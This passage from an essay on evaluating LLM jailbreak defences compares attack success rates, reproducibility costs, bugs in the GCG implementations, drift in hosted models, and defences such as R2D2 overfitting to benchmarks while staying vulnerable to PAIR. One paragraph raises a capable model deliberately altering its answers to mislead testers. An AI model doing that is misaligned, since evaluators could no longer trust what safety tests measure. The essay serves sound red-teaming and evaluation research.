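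Suppose a rival paper claims a gain of 50 points. Its record shows that the ASR fell from 95% to 45% on a different model, and that the judge scored every attempt instead of one final answer. The rival has the larger gain but the smaller relative reduction, at 53% against 65%, and neither figure ranks the defences because the tests differ. The first team could find out which defence works better in its own configuration by running the rival defence on the same 200 requests. It would not need to repeat the undefended run if the software and settings were unchanged.

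### Objections

Cost is the most obvious objection. Few teams could repeat Hong and colleagues' full experiment, but adding one new defence on all 11 models would take far less work, because the undefended results and the results for nine other defences already exist:

(6 × 17 + 5 × 21) × 100 = 20,700 outputs

That is still a lot for a small team, though a defence that works only on open models would need about half as many. But sharing a test saves work overall, as Beyer and colleagues also argue for shared prompt sets. If ten teams each publish one defence and rerun the other nine on their own selection of prompts, they need 100 sets of runs in total, compared with ten if they all use one shared test.

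An error in shared software can affect every paper that uses it. Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used implementations of GCG, in nanoGCG and HarmBench, often fail to remove special tokens and other text that a user couldn't send. They also report that researchers avoid toolkits because many are inflexible, unreliable or so complex that they hide mistakes, and because nobody guarantees to maintain them. Researchers get little career credit for maintenance. Beyer and colleagues have released a toolbox themselves, so they have an interest in shared software but also know its difficulties at first hand.

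A fair comparison would have to share its records as well as its code. If a toolkit saves the exact tokens it sent to the model and the model's complete answers, someone can find a mistake without understanding the whole program. Other researchers could also re-implement a small part of the test independently and check whether they get similar results.

Providers can change hosted models without notice, which is a problem for any protocol. Hong and colleagues treat their results for these models as measurements at a particular date, and suggest repeating the same configurations over time. To measure a gain, a tester can alternate defended and undefended requests over the same few days, so that an update is likely to affect both. Repeating some undefended requests at the end would show whether the model had changed.

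Designers can also tune their defences to a public standard. R2D2, a defence that HarmBench's creators trained against GCG, held up relatively well against other attacks that aim for the same opening phrases. Beyer and colleagues report that it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on those phrases. Training-free defences can be fitted to a benchmark too, and Hong and colleagues' 100 prompts and the outputs for every configuration are now public. Keeping some attacks secret, as well as some prompts, would help.

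Beyer and colleagues also consider the more basic objection that a capable model might change its answers to mislead the people testing it. Matching the settings of two runs would not solve this problem, because both could be misleading. Studying the model's internal activity might solve it, and they suggest this as an alternative to judging outputs alone.

### Signs of adoption

By 2026, major conferences were publishing work on these problems. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published the frameworks by Xu and colleagues and by Wang, Ji and colleagues, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published the critique by Beyer and colleagues. This shows that reviewers take the subject seriously, but not that they require other papers to follow the proposals.

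Two other large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, have had general reproducibility guidelines since at least 2023. Beyer and colleagues want mandatory rules written for each subfield, because authors tend to ignore general ones that don't fit their work. They also want reviewers to consistently reject papers that don't follow current best practice. They report that many new attack algorithms still come with their own code, even though shared toolkits are available.
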